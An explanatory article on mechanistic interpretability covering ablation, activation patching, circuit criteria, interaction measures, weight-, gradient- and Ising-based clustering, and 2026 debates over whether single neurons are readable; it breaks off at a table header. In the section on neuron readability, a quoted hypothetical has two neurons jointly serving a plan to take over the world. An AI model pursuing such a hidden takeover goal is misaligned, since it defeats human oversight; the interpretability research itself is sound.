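# Mechanistic Hypotheses from Clusters of Interacting Units in Trained Neural Networks

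## Units, circuits and the failure to find a localized circuit

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its inputs into outputs. Engineers design the training procedure, but the procedure sets the network's millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast the study of these internals with behavioural evaluation, which looks only at what a model does.

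Much of the work consists of looking for circuits, which are groups of connected parts of a network that each carry out one recognisable task, such as completing a sentence with the right name or detecting a curve in an image. If researchers find a small circuit, they can give a short explanation of how the network does the task. Sometimes they find none. They can then measure how strongly the parts interact, i.e., how much the effect of removing one part depends on whether another is still present. From these measurements, they can group the parts that interact most and conjecture what each group computes.

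In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues discussed the idea that a network might hold a concept across many parts, as Barez and colleagues recount. The "Circuits" programme, which Chris Olah and colleagues began in 2020, started from the more hopeful view that networks consist of understandable parts joined by algorithms a person can follow.

### Neurons, attention heads and learned features

A unit is any part of the network that a researcher treats as one element of the analysis. Most recent studies concern transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Every layer takes these numbers as input and adds its result to them. Each layer is either an attention layer or a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

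Each neuron in an MLP layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function to produce a single number, its activation. The neuron then adds a fixed vector w to the stream, scaled by that activation. In many current models, each neuron takes two weighted sums, passes one of them (the "gate") through the nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other sum, so the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. A negative activation moves the stream in the direction of −w instead of w, and the two signs may serve different purposes. Researchers therefore speak of a neuron's two poles and sometimes count poles rather than neurons.

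An attention head moves information from one token to another. For each token the head computes a query, and for that token and each one before it a key. The product of a query and a key is a score. If x holds the activations, one row per token, then the scores are, leaving out scaling and word position,

Z = x W_Qᵀ W_K xᵀ

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key weights. A function called softmax turns each row of scores into proportions that sum to one, and the head copies information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. Two further matrices, for values and outputs, determine what it copies and where in the residual stream the copy goes.

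A learned feature is a direction in a layer's activations, a particular mixture of neurons rather than a single neuron. In a Transformer Circuits Thread report on their model Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's researchers start from the hypothesis that networks represent meaningful concepts as such directions. Researchers usually find these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time.

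Researchers took this detour because many neurons looked polysemantic, meaning they responded to unrelated things. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes such neurons as a roadblock for the original circuits project, which tried to reverse engineer the image model InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. The favoured explanation was superposition. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines a network in superposition as one that represents more features than it has neurons, in directions that are nearly at right angles to one another.

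### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation is an intervention that tests what a unit contributes by replacing its output with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on another input. The damage Δ(S) is the loss of performance, on a stated metric, from ablating a set of units S. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly when intact and 70 without S, then Δ(S) is 20 points. The damage also depends on the replacement value. If a unit never outputs zero in normal operation, part of the damage from zeroing it comes from giving later layers an unusual input. Using the average instead keeps the unit's usual level and removes only the variation between inputs.

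Activation patching uses two inputs instead of one. Take the prompts "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" and "The Colosseum stands in the city of". The researcher records every activation on the first prompt, runs the model on the second, and at one chosen unit copies in the activation from the first. If the prediction moves from Rome to Paris, that unit carries information that separates the two prompts. A common score is the share of the gap that the copy closes:

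(patched − Colosseum) / (Eiffel − Colosseum)

where each term is the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome" in that run. A score of 0 means no effect and a score of 1 a complete reversal.

The result depends on the direction of copying. Suppose that either of two units can supply the city. Copying one of them from the Eiffel run into the Colosseum run produces "Paris", but copying one from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel run changes very little, because the other unit still supplies the right city. A researcher who only copies single units from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel run will conclude that neither unit matters.

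### What a localized circuit has to satisfy

Researchers usually require a localized circuit to be sufficient, complete and minimal, as well as small. A circuit is sufficient if the behaviour stays close to its normal level when every other unit is ablated. It is complete if it contains everything the network uses for the behaviour, so that ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour. A stricter test of completeness ablates the same few units in both the isolated circuit and the whole network. If the behaviour collapses in the circuit but survives in the whole network, the circuit lacks a part that the network can use instead of the ablated units. A circuit is minimal if it contains no unnecessary units.

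What counts as "close to normal" depends on the chosen threshold, and a circuit that reaches 80% of normal performance may be much smaller than one that reaches 95%.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) propose a stronger form of sufficiency, which requires the important components to reproduce the output whichever of the other components are ablated. They do so because a simpler test fails when two components cancel each other out. Ablating both leaves the output unchanged, but ablating either alone changes it. A test that ablates all the supposedly unimportant components at once would therefore pass both as unimportant, even though the output depends on each when the other is present.

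A researcher typically ranks all units by patching score, or by how much performance drops when each is ablated alone, then keeps only the top k and measures performance as k grows. In a successful search, performance climbs to nearly its normal level at a small k. The search can fail in several ways. Performance may rise slowly until the set includes a large part of the network. Ablating any single unit may have no noticeable effect, which leaves the ranking to chance. A small set may be sufficient for the task, but removing it from the intact network barely reduces performance. A set that works on one batch of prompts may also fail on the next.

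### Four explanations of a failed search

The computation may in fact be spread over many units that each contribute a little. If so, the damage should grow steadily as more of these units are ablated, regardless of the order, and ablating a group should do about as much damage as the sum of ablating its members separately. A computation spread out in this way can still be interpretable. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) studies heads in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, whose attention is broad and depends only weakly on content. It combines several of these heads into one linear summary of the surrounding text, which approximates their joint influence on later neurons. The study uses this summary to find first-layer neurons that respond to context, such as one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

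Redundant units produce a similar picture for a different reason. Suppose that losing unit A costs 1 point, losing unit B costs 2 points, and losing both costs 50. A ranking by single ablations puts both near the bottom, although the behaviour cannot do without the pair. The quantity that exposes them is the interaction,

I(A,B) = Δ({A,B}) − Δ({A}) − Δ({B})

which here is 50 − 1 − 2 = 47. A large positive value favours redundancy. A negative value indicates joint dependence: both units are necessary, so that once one has gone the loss of the other adds little. (The two components that cancel each other also give a negative value, since their joint damage is zero.) The practical obstacle is the number of combinations. Ten thousand units form about 50 million pairs, and pairs are not always enough. If each of three units can do the job alone, the loss of any two still costs nothing.

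Several different circuits may also do equally well. The network may contain separate routes to the same answer, so that a search finds one and the others sustain the behaviour after it is removed. Alternatively, the search may be choosing arbitrarily from a single pool of units. If twelve units contribute equally and any eight of them carry performance over the researcher's threshold, 495 different sets of eight pass the test, and the order in which the search tries them determines which one it returns. A sign of either situation is that repeated searches all succeed but return different circuits. Ablating those circuits together, which researchers also do to measure redundancy, then helps to distinguish separate routes from arbitrary selections from one pool.

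The remaining explanation is that the search used the wrong units. Suppose a network stores a quantity along a direction that runs evenly through 100 neurons. Ablating one neuron removes 1% of the quantity and ablating ten removes 10%, so every test on neurons suggests a widely spread computation, even though ablating that one direction would remove the whole quantity. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary by Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, which notes that a network can have an interpretable set of directions that don't line up with its neurons, even without superposition. This explanation gains support when a short list of some other unit can replace a long list of neurons or heads for the same behaviour, at the same level of performance.

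A failed search therefore shows only that one procedure, with one kind of unit, one metric, one ablation method and one threshold, returned no small set of units. That is not enough to conclude that the computation is distributed. Even evidence that many units are involved can be ambiguous. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that making a language model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. This could be because many neurons each contribute a little, or because the model has a few complete routes to the fact and all of them have to fail. The paper itself describes recall as running through several interpretable paths. To argue for a distributed computation, a researcher needs evidence against the alternatives: joint ablations with roughly additive effects, repeated searches, and at least one search with other units.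 Two bodies of work published in 2026 by the American startup Goodfire bear on the choice of units, and they support different conclusions for attention heads and for neurons.

### Attention behaviours that span several heads

Braun and colleagues divide the model's weights, instead of its activations, into units. They write each weight matrix as a sum of matrices called subcomponents, each of which responds to a single direction in its input and writes a single direction in its output. A helper network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the method turns unimportant subcomponents partly or wholly off, both in random combinations and in combinations chosen to do the most harm, and penalises any change in the model's output. A further penalty keeps the number of important subcomponents low. The model should then need only a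 few subcomponents for any given token, and removing any combination of the others should have little effect on its output.

They applied this to their own language model, which has four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The decomposition uses about 10,000 subcomponents, and an average token needs 205 of them, or 2.1%.

Braun and colleagues' clearest result concerns attention to the previous token, which many language models have. The usual method is to look for the head responsible. In this model that is head 1 of layer 1, but only about 60% of its attention falls on the previous token, and several other heads in the layer attend there too. The new units give a shorter description, with one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, active on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. Both have weight in several heads, and they reinforce each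 other at short distances across those heads. When the researchers ablated the layer's query subcomponents one at a time, only this one caused a large drop in attention to recent tokens. Subtracting the pair's contribution from the attention scores removed that attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong.

So the behaviour is spread across heads, but a single pair of query and key subcomponents produces it. The same query subcomponent, combined with a different key subcomponent, directs attention to earlier punctuation and line breaks, a few tokens back in some heads and much further back in another. A detector in the same layer for phrases such as "it is" and "there are" is less spread out, appearing mainly in one head and more weakly in a second.

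Braun and colleagues compared the parts of the residual stream that the heads sharing the previous-token behaviour read from, and found about as much overlap as between random matrices, or slightly less. They call this weak evidence that each head carries different information. If that is right, two heads can have the same attention pattern without being redundant, and a search that grouped heads by pattern alone would miss this difference.

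The previous-token ablations measured only attention, so they show what drives the attention pattern but not how much the model's predictions depend on it. The decomposition is also an imperfect copy of the model. Braun and colleagues measure its quality by the fraction of the original training that the model needed to perform equally well. This is 82% with all subcomponents on, 27% under random ablations, and between 8% and 12% when only the subcomponents marked as important stay on. For comparison, they cite 10% for a sparse autoencoder that replaces a single layer of GPT-4. The decomposition does worse still under deliberately harmful ablations. Its divergence from the original output rises from 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst combination to 25 after 160 steps, although the researchers argue that complete robustness would not be desirable. The results are good evidence that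 heads can be the wrong unit but much weaker evidence that these subcomponents are the right one, and they all come from one small model studied by the method's developers.

### Whether single neurons are readable after all

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported that MLP neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. They also built a method for tracing circuits directly on neurons.

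In October, Nick Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, had worked on the original circuits project and helped propose superposition as the explanation for polysemantic neurons. He now thinks the best-known examples of these neurons were misread. The most famous neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and he reads it as a detector of V-shapes, which both contain. He attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding during training to things related to those it already responds to. One neuron began with the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". He also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and data the same. He reports that 99–100% of the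 neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

Cammarata's main figure for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In a long footnote, he says the 90% figure depends on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what one accepts as a single thing, and he asks readers to take it as a broad indication. He calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

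The figure spread quickly alongside an older one, the 1.7% of neurons that his project at OpenAI had interpreted in 2023. The blogger thezvi, who liked the essay, objected that the two numbers are not directly comparable. The older one came from a different model, GPT-2 XL. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from that model, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. This comparison is fairer and still shows a large change, though the tools and the standard of judgement have also changed.

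A technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November, with Cammarata among its authors. The team studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and replaced the audit with experiments. When they kept only the strongest activations for each token and ablated the other 92.2%, the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by 2.9%. They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and used these connections to sort the neuron's uses into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that far outweighed the rest. Automated research agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model using only that description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Within the range of strong activations, activations simulated from the descriptions repaired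 73% of the repairable damage from ablating a neuron. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* quotes Nanda as calling the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He found its definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. The November experiments partly answer this, since a vague description would predict activations badly, but distinguishing passages that activate a neuron from random text is an easy test. Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, offer some independent support on a narrower question. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The same neuron can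 still serve unrelated concepts at different times. One in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the name "John" for both a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel.

Nanda's other objection matters more for the study of interactions. According to Hindustan Times, he argues that understanding some of what a neuron does does not guarantee a complete picture. In his example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could have a quite different role when it fires together with one that represents socks, with the two contributing to a plan to take over the world. If a later part of the network responds only when both neurons are active, correct descriptions of each neuron alone would not reveal that response. The modes of Tigges and colleagues partly address this objection, because they group a neuron's uses by which other neurons are active with it. But the modes would not include any combination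 too rare to occur in the sampled text.

Tigges and colleagues tested, among other things, whether only clusters of neurons have identifiable roles, and their results count against this in the one model they studied. But even if individual neurons are readable, a circuit may need many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), takes the same 2.9% rise in loss as a limit and measures how many neurons per token each of 23 open models needs to stay within it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises about twentyfold. This count is for next-word prediction in general rather than any one behaviour, so it sets no minimum size for a particular circuit. It suggests, though, that explanations in terms of neurons may grow longer as models grow, however legible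 each neuron is.

The two lines of work from Goodfire are compatible if the right unit depends on the part of the network, as its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he forecasts a set of different tools, including parameter decomposition for attention, and describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable. His company builds these tools, but the published results also tend to support his view. Heads divide attention behaviours badly, and neurons divide MLP computation better than most researchers believed in 2023.

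### From interactions to interventions

When researchers find no small circuit, they can look for clusters of interacting units instead. They choose their units and measure how strongly pairs of them interact, either directly, by ablating units together, or with less computation, from weights, gradients or how often units are active on the same inputs. These measurements form an interaction graph, with units as nodes and interaction strengths as edge weights. A clustering method then divides the graph into clusters whose units interact more strongly with one another than with units outside. For each cluster, the researchers conjecture a mechanism that specifies which units take part, what each one does, and how they depend on one another to produce the behaviour. They then ablate the whole cluster to see whether this has a larger effect than ablating random groups of the same kind. Finally,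 they test the conjecture by changing particular units in the cluster in ways for which it predicts a definite result, using interventions that played no part in finding the cluster or forming the conjecture.

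## Interaction inferred from weights, gradients and joint activity

Weights, gradients and joint activity take less compute to measure than the effects of ablating every pair of units. But they are only substitutes for the interaction I(i,j), which compares the damage from ablations, and any of them can give a strong edge between units that do not interact in that sense.

### Connection weights

The simplest interaction graph has neurons as nodes, and the strength of each edge is the absolute value of the weight between its two neurons. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) built such graphs for image classifiers. For fully connected networks, it joined neurons in adjacent layers and ignored biases. For convolutional networks, it used channels as nodes, where a channel is a set of identical neurons applied across the image. A small grid of weights links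 each channel to each channel in the next layer, and the sum of the grid's absolute values gave the edge strength.

Raw weights are not comparable, because two networks can have very different weights and compute the same function. Many networks use the nonlinear function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For any positive number c,

ReLU(c·x) = c·ReLU(x)

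Multiplying all of a neuron's incoming weights and its bias by c, and dividing all its outgoing weights by c, therefore leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. For example, if a neuron has one incoming weight of 2 and one outgoing weight of 3, rescaling with c = 10 changes them to 20 and 0.3. A clustering method would tend to group the original neuron with the neuron it feeds, but the rescaled one with the neuron that feeds it, even though the computation is identical.

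Giving every neuron a standard scale before comparing its connections solves this problem. One convention sets the length of each neuron's incoming weight vector to 1 and multiplies the outgoing weights by the original length, which gives 1 and 6 for both versions of the example. Another sets the standard deviation of each neuron's activation to 1 over a dataset. The two conventions can rank connections differently because a neuron with large incoming weights may vary little on real inputs.

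Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which divides each channel by its standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned factor. Filan and colleagues apply the same operations to the weights, so that each edge reflects the connection the network actually uses. In a separate experiment, where they trained networks to be easier to cluster, they also normalised the weights so that training could not improve the clustering score just by rescaling neurons.

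The gated neurons of current language models have the same freedom in the weighted sum that does not pass through the nonlinear function. Attention heads have more freedom because, ignoring word position again, replacing W_Q with M W_Q and W_K with (Mᵀ)⁻¹ W_K leaves every attention score unchanged for any invertible matrix M. Only the product W_Qᵀ W_K has a fixed meaning, so comparisons between heads should use products of this kind.

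Even properly scaled weights can look clustered by chance, because if a few weights are much larger than the rest, a random arrangement of them will also contain groups with strong internal connections. Filan and colleagues therefore compared trained networks with copies whose weights were shuffled within each layer. Six well-known networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, divided into clusters more cleanly than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Results for smaller networks were mixed. A mid-sized network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, generally divided more cleanly than its shuffled copies only when training combined dropout (switching off random neurons) with pruning (deleting small weights).

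One of their experiments indirectly connects clusters to function by training networks on pairs of images placed side by side. Some networks had to add the two images' class numbers, so they could process each image separately. For others, the two images always showed the same class. The first group was more clusterable than the second, relative to their shuffled copies. This suggests that independent subtasks make a network's weights more clusterable, but it does not establish what any particular cluster computes.

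A large weight shows only that one neuron could influence another. The first neuron has no influence if it is never active on real inputs, and another large weight may cancel its effect. The graph also represents some kinds of interaction better than others. Suppose neuron A feeds only neuron B, and B is the only route to the output. Removing A, B or both lowers performance by the same amount, say 10 points, so I(A,B) = 10 − 10 − 10 = −10. This is joint dependence, and the graph shows it as a strong edge. If A and B are instead in the same layer and either is enough to produce the output, their interaction is positive, but the graph has no edge between them.

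### Gradients and the Local Interaction Basis

For a given input, the gradient of a later unit with respect to an earlier one is the rate at which the later unit's activation changes with the earlier unit's. Unlike a weight, it depends on which neurons are active on that input. But it can be zero even when the earlier unit is essential. Suppose the later unit's activation rises from 0 to 1 as the earlier unit's activation z rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At z = 3 the gradient is zero, although setting z to zero would remove the whole response. Integrated gradients avoid this problem by averaging the gradient along the path from zero to the actual value, then multiplying by that value. At z = 3 the average is 1/3, and 3 × 1/3 gives the full response of 1.

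Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, replaced neurons with other units before using integrated gradients as edge weights. *The Local Interaction Basis* starts from the possibility that a layer has no more features than dimensions, and that these features don't line up with its neurons. If so, a suitable rotation and rescaling of the activations should reveal them. The Local Interaction Basis (LIB) is an attempt to find that transformation.

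The change of basis begins with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a layer's activations vary most over a dataset, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. LIB drops directions with almost no variation and rescales the rest to a variance of 1, which removes the arbitrary scale of individual neurons.

A direction can vary a great deal without having any effect on later layers, so LIB then uses gradients. For every input x, the researchers compute

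G_ij(x) = ∂(feature i in the next layer) / ∂(direction j in this layer)

They stack these matrices for all inputs into one tall matrix with a column for each direction j, and apply singular value decomposition. This gives perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly moving along it changes the next layer across the dataset. They drop directions with singular values near zero and scale the others by their singular values. Since the gradients refer to the next layer's features, the procedure starts at the last layer, where it uses only PCA without the rescaling, and works backwards. The researchers expected each feature to affect few features in the next layer, but they had no proof that this basis gives the sparsest interactions.

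The influence of feature j on feature i in the next layer, for input x, is the integrated gradient

A_ij(x) = f_j(x) · ∫₀¹ [∂F_i/∂z_j at z = α f(x)] dα

where f(x) holds this layer's features and F_i is the function by which the network computes feature i from them. The method treats biases as weights from an extra feature that always equals 1, so an input of zero gives an output of zero, and the influences on feature i add up to its value. The edge weight is the root mean square of A_ij(x) over the dataset. A plain average would let positive and negative influences cancel.

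Bushnaq and colleagues checked the edge weights by ablating edges. To remove only the influence of feature j on feature i, they set j to zero, computed the next layer, and kept only the value of i. They took all other values from an intact run and passed the combination through the rest of the network. They then removed edges, starting with the smallest, and counted how many had to remain for the network to keep its performance. A low count means that the interactions are sparse and that edge weight is a good guide to importance. Finally, they took the logarithm of each edge weight relative to the smallest edge that had to remain, and searched for modules with the Leiden algorithm, a standard graph-clustering method.

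The researchers compared LIB with PCA alone on networks of increasing difficulty. The easiest task was modular addition, in which a one-layer transformer adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. Such networks are known to represent numbers as waves of several frequencies, so good modules would separate the frequencies. To keep 99.9% accuracy, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA in the attention layer of all five trained networks, but in the MLP layer of only three. LIB was also better at excluding directions that later layers ignore. Over all five networks, it kept a total of 3 such directions in the middle layer, while PCA kept about 14. LIB's features were not consistently closer to a single frequency than PCA's. The modules mostly separated the frequencies in one network, which the researchers picked as their simplest and for which they adjusted the clustering.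 The modules were less clear in the other networks, and the researchers judged the module search unreliable.

LIB did best on five small fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10. Its interactions were sparser than those of PCA in every layer of every network, and keeping only 25 edges between each pair of layers left accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. A path of thick edges in the graph separated animals from vehicles. The direction at the end of this path scored 0.932 as a classifier of animals and vehicles, against 0.946 for the network's whole output, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. PCA spread the same distinction over several directions. Setting the direction to its average value for the image's true category raised the network's accuracy on all ten classes from 47.6% to 54.6%. This intervention gives the network part of the answer, so the gain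 is evidence that later layers use the direction to tell animals from vehicles. The networks were weak classifiers, only somewhat better than a regression on the raw pixels.

Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that LIB in its current form was not applicable to large language models. In GPT-2 Small, they could remove 80 to 95% of the edges in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1, which they considered a large rise, and LIB had only a slight and noisy advantage. Its features were no easier to interpret than principal components, and the first four mainly encoded a token's position in the text. Bushnaq and colleagues also found no evidence of modules. They suspected that the method's assumption that there are no more features than dimensions was wrong.

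They planned a version that would allow more features than dimensions. By then, Samuel Marks and colleagues had applied integrated gradients to sparse-autoencoder features, which can outnumber the dimensions. Dan Braun, LIB's lead engineer, went on to work on the parameter decomposition described in the previous section. LIB is now mainly of historical interest, but its method of measuring edges doesn't depend on its choice of units.

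Edges of this kind can still mislead. Language models normalise the residual stream by dividing it by a measure of its overall size, so every feature has some influence on every other through that division. Bushnaq and colleagues made the size a separate feature so that the division would not connect every feature to every other. A more basic limitation is that an edge measures how much one feature contributes to another, but not how contributions combine. Suppose two features both have the value 2, and a later unit either adds them or multiplies them. The unit's value is 4 in both cases, and integrated gradients assign 2 to each feature in both cases. Ablation distinguishes the two cases. If the unit adds, removing one feature lowers its value by 2 and removing both lowers it by 4. If it multiplies, removing either or both lowers it by 4. The interaction is the drop from removing both features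 minus the sum of the drops from removing each alone, which is 0 for addition and −4 for multiplication.

### Correlation and the Ising model

Units that are active on the same inputs may belong to the same mechanism. The usual first measure is the correlation between their activations, which requires only recordings and works for units in the same or different layers. But two units can correlate only because something else drives both. A neuron for French verbs and a neuron for accented letters will correlate because both respond to French text, whether or not one affects the other. Raw counts of joint activity are also misleading for a unit that is active on nearly every input, because it co-activates with every other unit.

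The Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, separates direct from indirect association among a set of units. Let s_i be +1 if unit i is active and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity s the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i)

The field h_i accounts for how often unit i is active overall. A positive coupling J_ij makes patterns in which i and j agree more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If J_ij is zero, the state of j does not help predict the state of i once the states of all the other units are known.

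Fitting the model directly is hard, because turning the right-hand side into a probability requires its sum over all patterns, and 100 units have about 10³⁰ of them. The way round this is to consider one unit at a time. With all the others held fixed, only two patterns remain, and every term that does not contain s_i cancels from their ratio:

log [p(s_i = +1 | others) / p(s_i = −1 | others)] = 2h_i + Σ_j 2J_ij s_j

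This is a logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several variables. The researcher runs one regression per unit, with all the other units as predictors, and halves the coefficients to obtain the couplings. The regressions for i and j each give an estimate of the coupling between them, and the researcher averages the two. Statisticians call this pseudo-likelihood.

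In an example with three units and no fields, A is coupled to B and to C with J = 1, but B is not coupled to C. When A is active, B and C are each active with probability e/(e + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.88, so s_B and s_C each average 0.88 − 0.12 = tanh(1) ≈ 0.76. When A is inactive, both averages are −0.76. B and C vary independently for a given state of A, so the average of s_B s_C is the product of the two averages, tanh(1)² ≈ 0.58, whether A is active or not. Since B and C are each active half the time, this is also their correlation. But the regression for B gives C a coefficient of zero, because when A is active, B is active 88% of the time whether C is active or not.

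Now suppose the researcher never recorded A. Adding up the probabilities for its two states gives

p(s_B, s_C) ∝ exp(s_B + s_C) + exp(−s_B − s_C)

which is about 7.52 when B and C agree and 2 when they differ. An Ising model of B and C alone has to match this ratio, so exp(2J) = 3.76 and J ≈ 0.66. The model fits perfectly, and more data would not change the result, yet it contains a coupling two-thirds the size of the real ones between two units that have none. In a trained network, A could be a neuron in an unrecorded layer, or a property of the input, such as its language, that no recorded unit represents.

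Roudi, Tyrcha and Hertz (2009), in *The Ising Model for Neural Data*, studied the effect of unrecorded units in a simulated piece of cortex with 1,000 neurons. They estimated the couplings among 20 neurons from recordings of those 20 alone, and again from recordings of 200 neurons that included them. The couplings were systematically larger when estimated from the 20 alone, but the strongest ones generally remained the strongest, so the ranking of couplings is more trustworthy than their size.

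Roudi and colleagues knew every connection in their simulated network, but found no significant relation between those connections and the Ising couplings. They thought this was because a coupling is the same in both directions, while nearly all the connections in their network were not. Connections in a language model also run one way, from earlier layers to later ones, so there is little reason to expect Ising couplings to match them. The Ising model also fitted less well as the number of neurons grew, and Roudi and colleagues advised caution beyond about 50.

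Some mechanisms also involve three units at once, while the Ising model contains only pairs. Suppose units 1 and 2 are each independently active half the time, and unit 3 is active when exactly one of them is. No two of these units are correlated, so all couplings are zero, even though any two units determine the third. Merchan and Nemenman (2016), in *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models*, extend this example with a unit 4 that is active when exactly one of units 2 and 3 is. Unit 4 then always matches unit 1, so an Ising model couples them strongly even though they do not interact directly. In their simulations of random networks with only three-way or four-way interactions, pairwise models often fitted well, especially when the interactions were strong and dense, so a good fit is not evidence that the units interact in pairs.

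### Couplings between the features of a sparse autoencoder

Researchers have applied Ising models to attention heads, a case discussed again with the group-ablation test, and to the features of sparse autoencoders. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts that vary continuously. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for days of the week form a circle, those for temperatures a line and those for years a helix. The paper calls such shapes manifolds and studies how a sparse autoencoder represents them when each of its features is a single direction.

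A few features may jointly span the space that contains the shape. They are then all active whenever the concept comes up, and their couplings are positive. Alternatively, the features can divide the shape between them, for example with one feature for each day of the week. These features are rarely active together, and their couplings are negative. The study also describes a mixture, "dilution", in which many overlapping features cover each region and the couplings have both signs. Bhalla and colleagues clustered features by the absolute value of the coupling, because grouping only features that are active together would put Monday and Tuesday in separate clusters.

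They fitted the couplings by pseudo-likelihood, solving all the regressions together so that J_ij = J_ji, and chose the penalty on coupling size using a statistical criterion that favours fewer couplings. Negative couplings make such a penalty essential. Their main autoencoder has 32,768 features, of which about 64 are active on each token, so an average feature is active on one token in 512. Two unrelated features of that frequency are both active on roughly one token in 260,000. If they are never active together in a smaller sample, an unpenalised regression will produce an extreme negative coupling, although the features may just be rare.

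Bhalla and colleagues first validated their grouping method on artificial data whose true groups they knew. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space, and built each data point from randomly chosen shapes. The couplings matched the true groups well when the autoencoder used roughly 8 to 16 features at a time, and less well with fewer or more. This test was easier than real text partly because the shapes occurred at random, with no topics to make different concepts appear together. Bhalla and colleagues argue that the Ising model removes such indirect correlations by construction, but it does so only when a measured feature accounts for them, as the example with A left out shows.

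In Llama, the researchers compared five measures on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and the simpler conditional co-activation (how often one feature is active when another is) separated the three concepts best. The correlation of activation strengths and the similarity of the features' directions failed to separate them. Nine features are too few to rank the two successful measures, but conditional co-activation takes much less computation. The full procedure then recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels, along with a group they had not looked for, related to measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. They also required each group's activations to vary mainly along a few directions, with a sharp drop in variation after those.

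None of these checks involved ablating a group. The researchers did move activations along a shape, and the model's predictions changed smoothly, for example from "cold" towards "warm". But they had located these shapes with labelled prompts, so the result supports the shapes and not the Ising groups. They also found that trained autoencoders mostly show dilution, where groups are hardest to recover. They describe recovering shapes from feature groups as a workaround until better methods for finding features exist.

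Two features can also be strongly coupled without interacting, if interaction is measured by the damage from zeroing them. Features for Monday and Tuesday, for example, could have a large negative Ising coupling because they are never active on the same input. Zeroing both then does the same damage on any given input as zeroing whichever one is active. Ignoring effects between tokens, the average damage from zeroing both is exactly the sum of the average damage from zeroing each alone, so the interaction is zero.

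## Interaction measured by ablating units together

To measure the interaction between two units directly, a researcher runs the network four times: intact, without i, without j, and without both. If f is the score in each run, with higher scores better, each damage is the intact score minus the score after the ablation. The formula for the interaction then becomes

I(i,j) = f(without i) + f(without j) − f(without both) − f(intact)

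Another way to write this is [Δ({i,j}) − Δ({i})] − Δ({j}). The bracketed term is the damage from ablating j when i is already ablated. The interaction is therefore how much ablating i changes the importance of j, and it is the same if i and j are swapped.

### A network of six units

Suppose a network has six on/off units, A to F, and its score is

4·(A or B) + 4·(C and D) + E + F

where "A or B" is 1 if at least one of the two is on, and "C and D" is 1 only if both are on. With every unit on, the score is 10. Ablating A or B alone costs nothing, because the other one keeps the first term at 4. Ablating C or D alone costs 4, and ablating E or F alone costs 1. Four of the fifteen pairs are enough to show the pattern:

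| Pair | Separate damages | Joint damage | I |
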